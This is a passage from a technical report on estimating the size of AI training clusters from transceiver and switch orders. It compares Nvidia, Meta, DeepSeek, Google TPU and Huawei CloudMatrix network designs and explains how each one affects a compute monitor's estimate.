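For the A100, the article gives six modules per GPU. That number corresponds to a three-tier network with one module at each end of every link, so 2L = 6. If the links to the servers are copper, the number falls to four.

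For the H100, the article gives a ratio of 2.5 modules per GPU, which covers only the 800G modules in the switches of a three-tier network. It applies this ratio to a cluster of 256 GPUs and 12 switches and gets 640 switch-end modules. But a cluster that small has two tiers, and 12 switches with 32 slots each hold only 384 modules, so the correct ratio is 1.5.

The article gives the GH200, an Nvidia system from 2023, a ratio of nine optical modules per GPU because it includes modules in the NVLink scale-up network. Adding 2.5 for a back-end network brings the ratio to 11.5. A monitor who used 11.5 for H100s would underestimate the size of a three-tier cluster by a factor of more than four.

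Even for a single network, the number of transceivers per GPU depends on which modules the buyer chooses. In *How Many Optical Transceivers Does an NVIDIA H100 Cluster Really Need?* (2024), the transceiver vendor ATOP counts 1,536 800G modules and 1,024 single-port 400G modules for Nvidia's 1,024-GPU design, or 2.5 per GPU. With the two-port modules on Nvidia's list, the total is 2.0 per GPU.

Some counts also include the front-end and storage networks. In a second design from Cisco (2026), for up to 1,152 GB300 GPUs, the back-end network for 576 GPUs has 1,728 switch-end 800G modules, or three per GPU. The bill of materials for the whole 576-GPU cluster lists 2,208 modules of the same model, or about 3.8 per GPU.

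### Estimating a cluster from an order

Suppose a monitor learns that a buyer has ordered 250,000 switch-end 800G modules and has good reason to think the accelerators are H100s with 400 Gbit/s each. Dividing the number of modules by the ratio for each network design gives 71,000 accelerators for four tiers, 100,000 for three and 167,000 for two.

The buyer may also have used copper between servers and leaf switches. Patel and Nishball estimate that copper would replace between a quarter and a third of the optical links in a large H100 cluster. The formula gives the same range when one link in four or one in three runs to a server. The leaf switches then need modules only for the ports that face the spines, and the switch-end ratio falls to L−1. With two tiers, the order could serve 250,000 accelerators. The table assumes 128-port switches with every port in use.

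| Design | Accelerators | Server-end optical ports | Switches | Fewest separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tiers, all optical | 71,000 | 71,000 | 3,900 | 1 |
| Three tiers, all optical | 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,900 | 1 |
| Three tiers, copper to servers | 125,000 | 0 | 4,900 | 1 |
| Two tiers, all optical | 167,000 | 167,000 | 3,900 | 21 |
| Two tiers, copper to servers | 250,000 | 0 | 5,900 | 31 |

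Server-end modules are the most useful additional evidence, because each accelerator has one server-end port however many tiers the network has. If the buyer also ordered 100,000 single-port 400G modules for servers, there are about 100,000 accelerators, and the ratio of 2.5 switch-end modules per server-end port confirms that the network has three tiers. If the monitor finds no server-end modules, the buyer either used copper or bought the modules from another supplier.

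This only works if the records separate switch modules from server modules. Cisco sells them under different names, since switch modules have their own heat sink and the modules for GB300 servers do not. Nvidia also gives them different model numbers. A customs entry that reads "800G transceiver" would not distinguish them when the servers use two-port modules, as in Nvidia's H200 design. Each accelerator then accounts for L modules in total, so 250,000 modules of unknown type would mean 62,500, about 83,000 or 125,000 accelerators for L = 4, 3 or 2.

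In an all-optical network, the switch count adds little to the module count. Regardless of the number of tiers, 250,000 modules fill 500,000 switch ports, or 3,900 switches with 128 ports each. Extra switches can indicate copper cabling. If the buyer ordered 5,900 switches, they have about 750,000 ports, and a third of those have no transceiver. Those ports may hold copper cables to as many as 250,000 accelerators.

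Ports without transceivers may also be empty. In Cisco's design for 4,608 GB300 GPUs, each leaf switch uses only 72 of its 128 ports. The cluster has 328 switches where the formula gives 216, and about a third of all ports are unused. A monitor who assumed that every port without a transceiver had a copper link would count more than 14,000 links that don't exist. Switch counts therefore tend to overstate the size of GB300 clusters, while the transceiver counts in both Cisco's and Nvidia's designs match the formula.

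The switch model also narrows the range, because it limits how large a network can be with a given number of tiers. If the switches have 128 ports, three tiers can connect over half a million accelerators, so nobody would build four for 71,000, and the lowest estimate can be ruled out. If they have 64 ports, a single network of 100,000 accelerators needs four tiers and 350,000 modules, more than the buyer ordered. The 250,000 modules could then serve one network of 71,000 accelerators or several smaller networks.

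The high estimates correspond to many small clusters. Two tiers of 128-port switches can connect at most 8,192 accelerators at full speed, so 167,000 accelerators would be spread over at least 21 separate networks. A builder might still link these networks through the front-end network or use low-communication training, but the result would differ from a single cluster of 167,000. The difference doesn't matter under an agreement that limits the total number of accelerators, but if the agreement limits the size of each cluster, the monitor needs to know which the buyer is building.

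All of these figures would halve if the accelerators were GB300s in two planes. The order would then serve 83,000 GPUs in two tiers or 50,000 in three. The cluster wouldn't necessarily have less computing power, because each GB300 GPU is much faster than an H100.

Cisco's smaller design suggests that a monitor cannot assume a cluster has two planes. The design also comes in a cheaper version with one plane, in which each GPU uses only half its network speed and the number of switch-end modules per GPU falls from three to 1.5. Both versions have one server-end module per GPU, so the monitor could again use the ratio of switch-end to server-end modules to tell which version the buyer chose.

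### Errors in the count

In a standard design, the largest error probably comes from counting equipment that belongs to other networks. In Nvidia's H200 parts list, the storage network uses the same switch model and the same switch-end transceiver as the back-end network, and adds 16 switches and 369 transceivers. The cluster has 1,016 GPUs, but a monitor who attributed all 64 switches to the back-end network would estimate 1,365, and one who attributed all 1,905 transceivers to it would estimate 1,270. If a fifth of the 250,000 modules in the example went to storage, the three-tier estimate would fall from 100,000 GPUs to 80,000.

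Back-end modules are easier to identify in the Rubin NVL8 system. Its storage and front-end networks run at 400 Gbit/s per link, so all the 1.6T modules on the list belong to the back-end network.

Buyers also install capacity before they need it. In its guides to the H200 and the Rubin NVL8, both titled *Network Fabrics*, Nvidia recommends building the network for whole blocks of servers even if the buyer has fewer, and leaving the spare capacity unused. The excess is large in small clusters. A single GB300 rack needs the same 12 switches and 288 switch-to-switch modules as two racks, so it has five switch-end modules per GPU instead of three. With seven racks, where the buyer installs the network for eight, the excess is about a tenth.

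Plans for a larger cluster can distort the estimate. Cisco advises customers who expect to exceed 4,608 GPUs to build three tiers from the start to avoid rewiring later. Such a customer has five switch-end modules per GPU even while the cluster is small. A monitor who inferred two tiers from the size of the order would overestimate the cluster by two thirds. Spare modules also raise the estimate, though probably by much less in a first order.

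Other errors make the estimate too low. A buyer may use several suppliers, so a monitor who has only one supplier's records can establish only a minimum size. When accelerators share network ports, as in DeepSeek's A100 cluster, a count that assumes one port per accelerator can miss most of them.

Orders for several sites cause both kinds of error at once. Suppose a cloud company orders equipment for fifty clusters of 2,000 H100s each in a single order. Each cluster fits into two tiers of 64-port switches, so the company needs 150,000 switch-end modules. A monitor who assumed the modules were for one three-tier cluster would estimate 60,000 accelerators. That is thirty times the size of any cluster the company is building, but 40,000 fewer accelerators than its total. The monitor could correct this error if they could get the delivery addresses.

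## Correcting for designs that use fewer optics

The estimates so far assume a full fat tree. Optics and switches are expensive enough that large builders look for cheaper designs, so a monitor who applies the standard ratio to their orders will usually count too few accelerators. The examples below use one hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100s, each with 400 Gbit/s of network bandwidth, connected by 128-port switches. A full three-tier fat tree for this cluster needs 2.5 switch-end 800G modules per accelerator.

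### Copper between servers and switches

Nvidia recommends connecting the eight GPUs of a server to eight different leaf switches, so that each GPU can reach its counterparts in many other servers through a single switch. Those leaf switches can be up to 50 meters away, which is too far for copper. A builder who instead puts the leaf switches in the middle of each rack can use copper for all the links to that rack's servers. Patel and Nishball calculate that these copper links replace 98,304 transceivers in a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs.

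That number covers only the server end of the links. The leaf switches also need 49,152 fewer two-port modules, which lowers the switch-end ratio from 2.5 to 2.

This design slows all-to-all traffic because more of it has to pass through the spine switches. Patel and Nishball don't estimate how much slower training becomes. They note that copper, besides being cheaper, fails less often, and that a 64-port InfiniBand switch draws 747 watts with copper cables but up to 1,500 watts with optical modules. Meta uses copper between servers and leaf switches in a cluster of 24,000 GPUs, so at least one leading developer finds the slowdown acceptable.

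### Less capacity in the top tier

Meta's cluster is also the best-documented case of oversubscription. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao et al., 2024) reports that Meta trained a large version of Llama 3 on 16,000 of the cluster's GPUs. To keep the top tier from slowing training, Meta's scheduling software uses each server's position in the network to divide the job so that little traffic crosses between the full-speed islands, which Meta calls zones.

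According to Gangidi and colleagues, the exchanges that add up gradients or share parameters tolerate oversubscription, but all-to-all exchanges need the full bandwidth. At Meta's 7:1 oversubscription, each GPU gets about 57 Gbit/s when all GPUs send to other zones at once. That is enough for data parallelism for Llama 3.1 405B, which needs about 8 Gbit/s, but not for DeepSeek-V3's expert traffic, estimated earlier at 130 Gbit/s or more. A developer of such a model would have to keep the experts for each copy within one zone.

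In theory, 7:1 oversubscription at the top tier cuts the number of links there to a seventh. This lowers the switch-end ratio of a three-tier network from 2.5 to about 1.6, or to 1.1 if the servers connect over copper.

Meta's actual cluster has a higher ratio. *Meta's H100 clusters* reports that Meta installed twice as many links between leaf and spine switches as the GPUs can fill, because its type of Ethernet handles congestion poorly. The extra links add one 800G module per GPU, which raises the ratio to about 2.1 (or 2.3, if the 7:1 is relative to the doubled links), compared with 2 for a full-speed three-tier network with the same copper cables. A monitor who had read only that Meta oversubscribes its network 7:1 would therefore overestimate the number of GPUs by a factor of nearly two. The actual number of modules is higher still, because Meta used 400G modules between leaf and spine,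 and each carries half as much as an 800G module.

Oversubscription saves more modules when a full network would need four tiers. Patel and Nishball describe a design with 64-port switches in which four groups of 24,576 H100s each have a full three-tier network, and a fourth tier with 7:1 oversubscription joins the groups. By the formulas, this design needs 2.6 modules per GPU instead of 3.5, which saves about 84,000 modules, though they still call it extremely expensive. Joining the groups through the front-end network is cheaper but may not stay so, because mixture-of-experts models send so much data that this network may have to grow until it costs as much as the back-end one.

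### Leaving out the links between rails

In Nvidia's recommended layout, each GPU shares leaf switches with the GPUs that have the same number in other servers. Engineers call each such group a rail, and spine switches connect the rails. *Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023), a paper from MIT and Meta, proposes leaving out every switch that connects different rails. If GPU 1 in one server has data for GPU 2 in another, it passes the data over NVLink to GPU 2 in its own server, which sends it along the second rail.

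The proposal rests on a calculation of how much data GPUs exchange during training. When developers train models of up to a trillion parameters with the usual mix of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, more than 99% of GPU pairs exchange no data. In the trillion-parameter case, GPUs in the same server exchange about 300 gigabytes, while GPUs in different servers exchange only about 6. None of those 6 gigabytes has to move from one rail to another, so the spine switches carry no traffic.

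Mixture-of-experts models do send data between rails, and the detour over NVLink takes time. The slowdown is roughly the network link's speed divided by NVLink's, which for an H100 is 400 Gbit/s over 3.6 Tbit/s. Wang and colleagues put it at 8.2% for A100 servers and 11.2% for H100 servers. It affects only the all-to-all exchanges, which made up 27% of the traffic in their example of a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 128 GPUs. A model like DeepSeek-V3 may well spend a larger share of its time on these exchanges.

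Wang and colleagues calculated training times without building the network. Their method came within 1.8% of published results for a trillion-parameter model and within 10.8% for a 22-billion-parameter model. Their equipment counts are as follows.

| GPUs | Ports per switch | Switches, full network | Switches, rail-only | Transceivers, full network | Transceivers, rail-only | Network cost saved |
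|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 64 | 2,560 | 1,536 | 196,608 | 131,072 | 38% |
| 32,768 | 128 | 1,280 | 256 | 196,608 | 65,536 | 77% |
| 32,768 | 256 | 384 | 128 | 131,072 | 65,536 | 62% |
| 65,536 | 64 | 5,120 | 3,072 | 393,216 | 262,144 | 38% |
| 65,536 | 128 | 2,560 | 1,536 | 393,216 | 262,144 | 38% |
| 65,536 | 256 | 1,280 | 256 | 393,216 | 131,072 | 77% |

The transceiver columns count one 400G module at each end of every link, including the server end, so a full three-tier network has six per GPU. A rail-only network has four or two, which is a third to two thirds fewer. The cost falls by somewhat more than that because the builder saves proportionally more on switches.

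These savings depend on very large scale-up networks. In the second row, 256 switches with 128 ports each serve 32,768 GPUs in a single tier. This requires 256 rails of 128 GPUs, and so 256 GPUs in each scale-up network. Nvidia announced such a machine, the DGX GH200, in 2023, but most H100s are in servers of eight. With eight-GPU servers, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have eight rails of 12,500. Two tiers of 128-port switches can connect at most 8,192 GPUs, so each rail would need three tiers, the same as the full network, and the builder would save no optics. With 72-GPU racks, the cluster would have 72 rails of about 1,400 GPUs. Each rail would fit in two tiers, and the switch-end ratio would fall to 1.5.

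DeepSeek has built a network very close to the eight-GPU version, which Zhao and colleagues call a multi-plane network. Each of a server's eight GPUs connects to its own separate two-tier network, or plane, and traffic between planes goes through NVLink or the server's internal wiring. With 64-port switches, eight planes of 2,048 GPUs connect 16,384 GPUs using 768 switches. Zhao and colleagues estimate that this network costs $4,390 per GPU, compared with $7,500 for a three-tier network of 65,536 GPUs. The formulas give 1.5 switch-end modules per GPU for the multi-plane network and 2.5 for the three-tier one.

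DeepSeek deployed only a little over 2,000 GPUs in this layout, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to policy and regulatory constraints. They rewired the cluster to train DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 GPUs with each layout. The multi-plane network processed 272.8 billion tokens per day and the ordinary one 272.5 billion, a difference within measurement error. This is good evidence that separate planes don't slow training, even for a mixture-of-experts model. But the test didn't use fewer optics, because 2,048 GPUs fit into two tiers of 64-port switches, 96 in total, with either layout. The saving begins only above that size.

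At 100,000 GPUs, DeepSeek's layout would need three tiers, compared with four for a full network of 64-port switches and three for one of 128-port switches. Between those sizes, the saving is probably real and in use. *RailX* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba connects 15,000 GPUs at 400 Gbit/s with 360 switches of 51.2 Tbit/s, or 128 ports each. That is about three ports per GPU, the ratio for a two-tier network. But 15,000 is nearly twice as many GPUs as a single two-tier network of these switches can join, so Alibaba must have split up the network in some way.

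### Replacing electrical switches with mirrors

Google arranges its TPUs in a torus, a grid whose opposite edges connect. Each TPU links directly to six neighbors without a switch. One rack holds a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, and 16 links leave each of its six faces. *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025) lists 96 optical fibers, 80 copper cables and 64 circuit-board traces per rack for the Ironwood generation of TPUs.

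The fibers run to optical circuit switches, which steer the light with tiny mirrors and can connect any rack to any other. These switches never convert the light into an electrical signal, so they have no transceivers. The only transceivers are at the TPUs. They are 800G modules, and there are 96 for every 64 chips, or 1.5 per TPU. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) get the same ratio in *TPUv7* by counting the outward-facing sides of each chip, from none for the eight chips in the middle of the cube to three for the eight at the corners. For a full pod of 9,216 chips, 48 optical circuit switches are enough.

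A torus is slow at all-to-all traffic, since most messages pass through other chips. Google can reduce the problem by turning the mirrors so that the links connect in a twisted pattern. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports that in tests on an earlier generation, twisting raised all-to-all throughput by 63% on 128 chips and by 31% on 256. The paper puts the whole optical network at under 5% of the system's cost. Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, according to Patel and colleagues, so it evidently doesn't find the torus a serious handicap.

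The figure of 1.5 modules per TPU is a minimum because it covers only the network inside a pod, which for Google is the scale-up network. A cluster of 100,000 Ironwood TPUs would need 150,000 modules for its eleven pods, and more for the separate data-center network that joins them. Patel and colleagues believe that network can connect up to 147,456 chips. A monitor who tracked only switch ASICs would miss the pods' internal networks, because optical circuit switches don't contain switch ASICs. The transceivers are distinctive because they combine eight wavelengths and both directions of traffic on a single fiber, so an order for them would point to Google or to someone copying its design.

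RailX is a proposal to connect more than 100,000 chips through a single layer of optical circuit switches. Very short links join up to 49 chips into a flat grid, and each row and column of these grids has its own group of switches. Feng and colleagues estimate that the network for 200,704 chips would cost $1.3 billion, compared with $83.7 billion for a four-tier fat tree of about the same size. Their prices imply about five 400G transceivers per chip for RailX and 288 for the fat tree.

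The comparison overstates RailX's savings, because it gives every chip 36 links of 400 Gbit/s, and a full fat tree at that speed would be extremely expensive. An ordinary three-tier H100 network has only six 400G link ends per GPU, so RailX would save few transceivers over it, though RailX's chips would have much faster links to their neighbors. Feng and colleagues have only simulated RailX so far, and a monitor can probably ignore it until someone builds the grids of chips it requires.

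### Racks with copper scale-up networks

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack uses more than 5,000 copper cables for its scale-up network. When Nvidia announced it in March 2024, chief executive Jensen Huang said that with optics, the transceivers and related chips alone would have used 20 kilowatts. Some investors concluded that AI clusters would need fewer transceivers. In *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman*, Patel and Nishball (2024) argued that these investors had misunderstood Huang. H100 servers didn't use optics for their scale-up network either, and the new rack still has 72 back-end ports, one for each GPU. Patel and Nishball thought customers would leave those ports empty only if they bought a single rack, and that nobody would do that.

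Nvidia's later systems support their argument. By the counts in the previous section, the GB300 NVL72 needs as much switch-end bandwidth per GPU as the eight-GPU Rubin NVL8, and Vera Rubin NVL72 probably needs twice as much. Google's Ironwood has a much larger scale-up network, with 9,216 chips, but copper reaches only within a rack, so that network needs optics to connect its racks. A bigger scale-up network did not reduce the number of transceivers in any of these systems.

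A builder could still save optics by leaving some ports empty, though this would slow training. In calculations for the rail-only design, Wang and colleagues found that raising the network speed from 100 to 400 Gbit/s per GPU improved a trillion-parameter model's time per training step by 35.9% with eight-GPU servers but by only 8.0% with 256 GPUs in each scale-up network. A builder with the larger machines could therefore give up three quarters of the back-end bandwidth and lose only about 8% of the training speed. Racks of 72 GPUs fall in between, probably closer to the larger machines, since the benefit for this model leveled off above 32 GPUs.

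This works only if one copy of the model fits in a rack. Traffic from tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism then stays on copper, and the back-end network carries little besides gradients. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20.7 terabytes of memory, nearly twice the 10.8 terabytes needed to train a model the size of GPT-4, so many models would fit.

Each training step also has to last long enough for the gradients to be sent. Training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 GPUs took about 20 seconds per step, with around 63 million tokens in each. If every rack of 72 GPUs held one copy of the model, each GPU would have to send 19 gigabytes of gradients per step, which takes 1.5 seconds over a 100G link and fits easily in a 20-second step. But if 100,000 GPUs of the same speed shared those 63 million tokens, a step would last only 0.4 seconds. An 800G link could send the gradients in half that time, but with a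 100G link the GPUs would be idle most of the time.

Cutting back-end ports is therefore most plausible for clusters of a few thousand GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs, this would require much larger batches, less frequent synchronization, or a model that does more computation per parameter. The trillion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues studied does more computation per parameter because it uses all its parameters for every token. Commercial buyers also have a reason to fill every port, since they may want to use the racks for something else later. That reason would be weaker for a government that could get racks but not enough transceivers.

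### What an order could mean

The order for 250,000 switch-end modules in the previous section could serve 100,000 H100s in a network with three full tiers, or 125,000 if copper cables connected the servers. If the GPUs had the same 400 Gbit/s each but were in 72-GPU racks, the order would serve 167,000 with a rail-only network, or 400,000 if the builder used only a quarter of the back-end ports. The last two cases are hypothetical, so without other information the monitor should give most weight to estimates between 100,000 and 125,000.

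Server-end modules remain a good check on rail-only and multi-plane networks, but they give too low a count where the builder leaves ports empty.

The table assumes 100,000 accelerators with 400 Gbit/s each and 128-port switches, except for Google's torus and RailX, which have their own link speeds.

| Design | Switch-end 800G modules per accelerator | Switch-end modules in total | Optical ports at the accelerators | Deployed at scale? |
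|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fat tree, three tiers | 2.5 | 250,000 | 100,000 | In smaller clusters |
| Mid-rack switches, copper to servers | 2.0 | 200,000 | 0 | Yes, as part of Meta's design |
| 7:1 top tier, optics to servers | 1.6 | 164,000 | 100,000 | Only with Meta's other changes |
| Meta's design (copper to servers, doubled leaf-spine links, 7:1 top tier) | 2.1 | 214,000 | 0 | Yes, 24,000 GPUs |
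| Rail-only or DeepSeek's planes, eight-GPU servers | 2.5 | 250,000 | 100,000 | About 2,000 GPUs |
| Rail-only, 72-GPU racks | 1.5 | 150,000 | 100,000 | No, calculated only |
| 72-GPU copper racks, all ports used | 2.5 | 250,000 | 100,000 | Yes, Nvidia's standard design |
| 72-GPU copper racks, a quarter of ports used | 0.6 | 62,500 | 25,000 | No |
| Google's torus | 0 | 0 | 150,000 at 800G, plus links between pods | Yes, 9,216 TPUs per pod |
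| RailX | 0 | 0 | About 510,000 at 400G | No, simulated only |

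## Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and designs that use more optics

Huawei uses far more optics per accelerator than the builders described so far. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech he gave as Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu (2025) said the company concentrates on connecting more chips because it has no access to the most advanced chip manufacturing. Huawei introduced the CloudMatrix 384 in 2025. It joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in one optical scale-up network and needs about eighteen 400G transceivers per chip, while an ordinary two-tier H100 network needs four.

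### How the system joins 384 chips

An Ascend 910C has about a third of the computing speed of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, so matching a GB200 rack of 72 Blackwells takes around 230 of them. In ordinary eight-chip servers, they would have to exchange most of their data over a back-end network, which is usually too slow for tensor parallelism. Huawei instead extends the scale-up network across 16 racks. Xu says copper can connect two cabinets at most, so a network of this size needs optical links.

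The system has three networks, which *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls planes. The Unified Bus (UB) plane is the scale-up network. The RDMA plane is the back-end network, which connects one CloudMatrix to others. The VPC plane is the front-end network.

Twelve of the racks hold 48 servers in total, each with eight accelerators, four ordinary processors and seven UB switch chips. The other four racks hold 112 more switch chips in seven groups of 16. Each switch chip in a server is assigned to one group and has a link to all 16 chips in it. This makes a two-tier network without oversubscription. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, report that sending data between servers rather than within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of latency.

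The scale-up network thus has 448 switch chips for 384 accelerators. The switch chips run Huawei's own protocol, so a monitor who tracked only Ethernet and InfiniBand switches would miss them.

### Checking the transceiver count

The usual figure of 6,912 transceivers comes from another SemiAnalysis report, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). It describes 400G linear-drive modules, which have no DSP, and attributes 14 per chip to the scale-up network. Huawei's paper describes the wiring, which allows a partial check of these figures.

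The servers' switch chips have

48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376 links

to the other racks. Liao, in *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, gives the scale-up network a total bandwidth of 1,075,200 Gbit/s. That is 2,800 Gbit/s per accelerator, or seven 400G modules' worth, and exactly 200 Gbit/s per link. If two links share a 400G module at each end, 5,376 links need 5,376 modules, which is 14 per chip. If each link had its own modules, the number would be twice as high.

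Xu's speech supports the bandwidth figure. He gives the next chip, the Ascend 950, a bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second, 2.5 times that of the 910C. The 910C would then have 0.8 terabytes per second, or about 3,200 Gbit/s each way if Xu counts both directions.

The back-end network needs another 1,536 modules, according to BestHub, a site whose account draws on SemiAnalysis. That is four per chip, which matches the formula 2L for a two-tier network with one 400G link per accelerator. The two networks together need 6,912 modules, or 18 per chip. The published ratios of 14 and 18 are both correct and differ because only the second includes the back-end network.

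Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the same number of modules but describes them as 800G. That is probably a mistake, since the article relies on SemiAnalysis and 800G modules would have twice the bandwidth the chips can use. The count of 6,912 is an outside estimate. Huawei's wiring is consistent with it but doesn't show how many links share a module.

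### Comparison with an Nvidia rack

TechRadar's *No Nvidia?* reports 180 petaflops for the GB200 NVL72 and 300 for the CloudMatrix, both at 16-bit precision. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second. The table assumes that each Nvidia GPU has 400 Gbit/s of back-end bandwidth and that both back-end networks have two tiers, with a 400G module at each end of every link.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
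|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Petaflops | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Petaflops per accelerator | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| Power | about 500 kW | about 120 kW | 4.1 |
| Optical modules, scale-up | 5,376 | 0 | – |
| Optical modules, back-end | 1,536 | 288 | 5.3 |
| Optical modules, total | 6,912 | 288 | 24 |

For the same computing power, Huawei's system uses about 2.5 times as much electricity and 14 times as many optical modules. Patel and colleagues don't think the electricity use will hold Huawei back, because China is short of advanced chips but has plenty of electricity. A builder elsewhere with good chips and limited electricity would have little reason to copy the design.

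### What the wrong ratio does to an estimate

Suppose a monitor learns of an order for 691,200 transceivers, all 400G. They are for 100 CloudMatrix systems, which have 38,400 accelerators and 30,000 petaflops in total. The monitor doesn't know this and assumes they are for an Nvidia cluster with 400 Gbit/s per GPU.

| Assumed cluster | Modules per accelerator | Estimated accelerators | Accelerators overstated by | Computing power overstated by |
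|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, three tiers | 6 | 115,200 | 3× | 3.8× |
| H100, two tiers | 4 | 172,800 | 4.5× | 5.7× |
| GB200, three tiers | 6 | 115,200 | 3× | 9.6× |
| GB200, two tiers | 4 | 172,800 | 4.5× | 14× |

The error in computing power is larger because the monitor also mistakes Huawei's chips for faster ones. The monitor would estimate fewer chips if it assumed the order was for newer Nvidia systems. The same order would serve 86,400 GB300s in a two-tier network. With Vera Rubin, the estimate would be 43,200 GPUs, which is coincidentally close to the true number of chips but would still greatly overstate the computing power.

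Counting server-end ports is usually the best check, but here it makes the estimate worse. Each 910C accounts for seven scale-up modules and one back-end module at the server, so a monitor who assumed one module per accelerator would estimate 307,200 chips, eight times too many. The monitor could catch the mistake by comparing the number of modules at the two ends. A CloudMatrix has ten modules per chip in the switch racks and eight in the servers, a ratio of 1.25, while an ordinary all-optical network with two tiers has a ratio of three. But Huawei may well use the same module at both ends of a scale-up link, in which case the monitor couldn't work out the ratio from the order.

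Electricity use is an easier way to tell the two apart. Excluding cooling, one hundred CloudMatrix systems draw about 50 megawatts, and 172,800 GB200s would draw nearly 300. A monitor who can find the site and estimate its power supply could distinguish them even if the transceiver records are poor.

A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and apply the CloudMatrix ratio to an ordinary cluster. Not every buyer of Huawei chips has a CloudMatrix, and Chinese companies also have Nvidia clusters. If the 691,200 modules were for ordinary eight-chip servers with a two-tier network, a monitor who divided by 18 would count only 38,400 of the 172,800 accelerators. The monitor should use the higher ratio only with some evidence of a CloudMatrix, such as Huawei's part numbers or an order for its switch racks.

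### Why the optics don't show training

Huawei's paper mostly describes the CloudMatrix as a machine for inference. Zuo and colleagues use it to serve DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model, and spread the experts over 320 dies, one per die. Each 910C chip contains two dies. Each chip generates 1,943 tokens per second while every user waits less than 50 milliseconds per token. A second paper, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), also deals with running models for customers.

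The system can also train models. Zuo and colleagues say Huawei designed it for both training and inference, before mixture-of-experts models became common. Every customer gets the same scale-up network, so the 14 modules per chip have a likelihood ratio of about one and don't help a monitor distinguish between the two uses. The back-end network isn't much better evidence, because Huawei's inference design uses it to transfer the KV cache.

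The number of systems joined together is probably better evidence of training. In Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei designs computing system linking one million artificial intelligence processors* (2026), the chief scientist of HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design company, says that clusters of around 256,000 chips are for training. Serving a model rarely requires that many chips to work together, although a cloud company might buy that many to serve separate customers.

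### The Atlas 950 and 960

Huawei sells the hardware behind the CloudMatrix as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. In September 2025 Xu announced two much larger successors, the Atlas 950 with up to 8,192 chips and the Atlas 960 with up to 15,488. The versions Huawei presented in 2026 are smaller.

| System | Most chips, as announced in 2025 | Most chips, as presented in 2026 | Date announced in 2025 | Status in late 2026 |
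|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 900 A3 (CloudMatrix 384) | 384 | 384 | On sale since March 2025 | Over 1,000 deployed |
| Atlas 950 | 8,192 | 1,024 on display | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Inference version on sale, training version in testing |
| Atlas 960 | 15,488 | 4,096 (Atlas 960E) | Fourth quarter of 2027 | Launched in September 2026, no deployments reported |

*从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) says the Atlas 950 that Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had 16 compute cabinets with 64 chips each, or 1,024 in total, but still gives 8,192 as the maximum. However, 中評社's *華為發布新一代AI算力基礎設施*, which cites the state news agency Xinhua, says the Atlas 960 raised the limit to 4,096 chips from 1,024 in the previous generation. Customers therefore probably cannot yet buy the larger Atlas 950.

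Huawei first sold the Ascend 950PR, a chip mainly for inference. Its cloud service for Ascend 950 clusters was due to open in China on September 30, 2026 and abroad two months later, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The 950DT, which Huawei intends for training and generating text, is scarcer. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that a cluster of 950DTs for foreign customers began operating in November. But the systems for training were still in testing in late 2026, and Xu expected large deliveries around the end of the year, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026). New buyers of the 950DT had to wait about a year.

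Xu's announcement of the Atlas 950 doesn't give the number of transceivers, and the CloudMatrix ratio may not apply. At 2 terabytes per second, counting both directions, each chip can send 8 Tbit/s, as much as ten 800G modules carry. If every link were optical, another ten modules at the switches would bring the total to 20 per chip. But 陶 reports that the links inside a cabinet are electrical and that optical circuit switches connect the cabinets, as in Google's pods, so the number could be ten or fewer. Until someone publishes a parts list, a monitor would have to treat any estimate of chip numbers from Atlas 950 optics as uncertain by at least a factor of two.

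newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), a company press release, says that linking the Atlas 960E's 4,096 chips would have taken 48,000 ordinary 800G modules, or nearly 12 per chip. Huawei instead mounts 5,500 of its own 7.2 Tbit/s optical engines close to the chips. An order for plug-in transceivers would therefore include none for the scale-up network, although it could still include modules for the network between systems.

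### Whether other makers do the same

Google also uses optics for scale-up links, but with far fewer modules per chip. Ironwood has 1.5 modules of 800G per TPU, which carry 1.2 Tbit/s, compared with 5.6 Tbit/s for the fourteen 400G modules of a 910C. Nvidia designed a system in 2022 that would have joined 256 H100s with optical links. Patel and colleagues say it never went into production because the transceivers and the second tier of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Nvidia uses copper in its 72-GPU racks.

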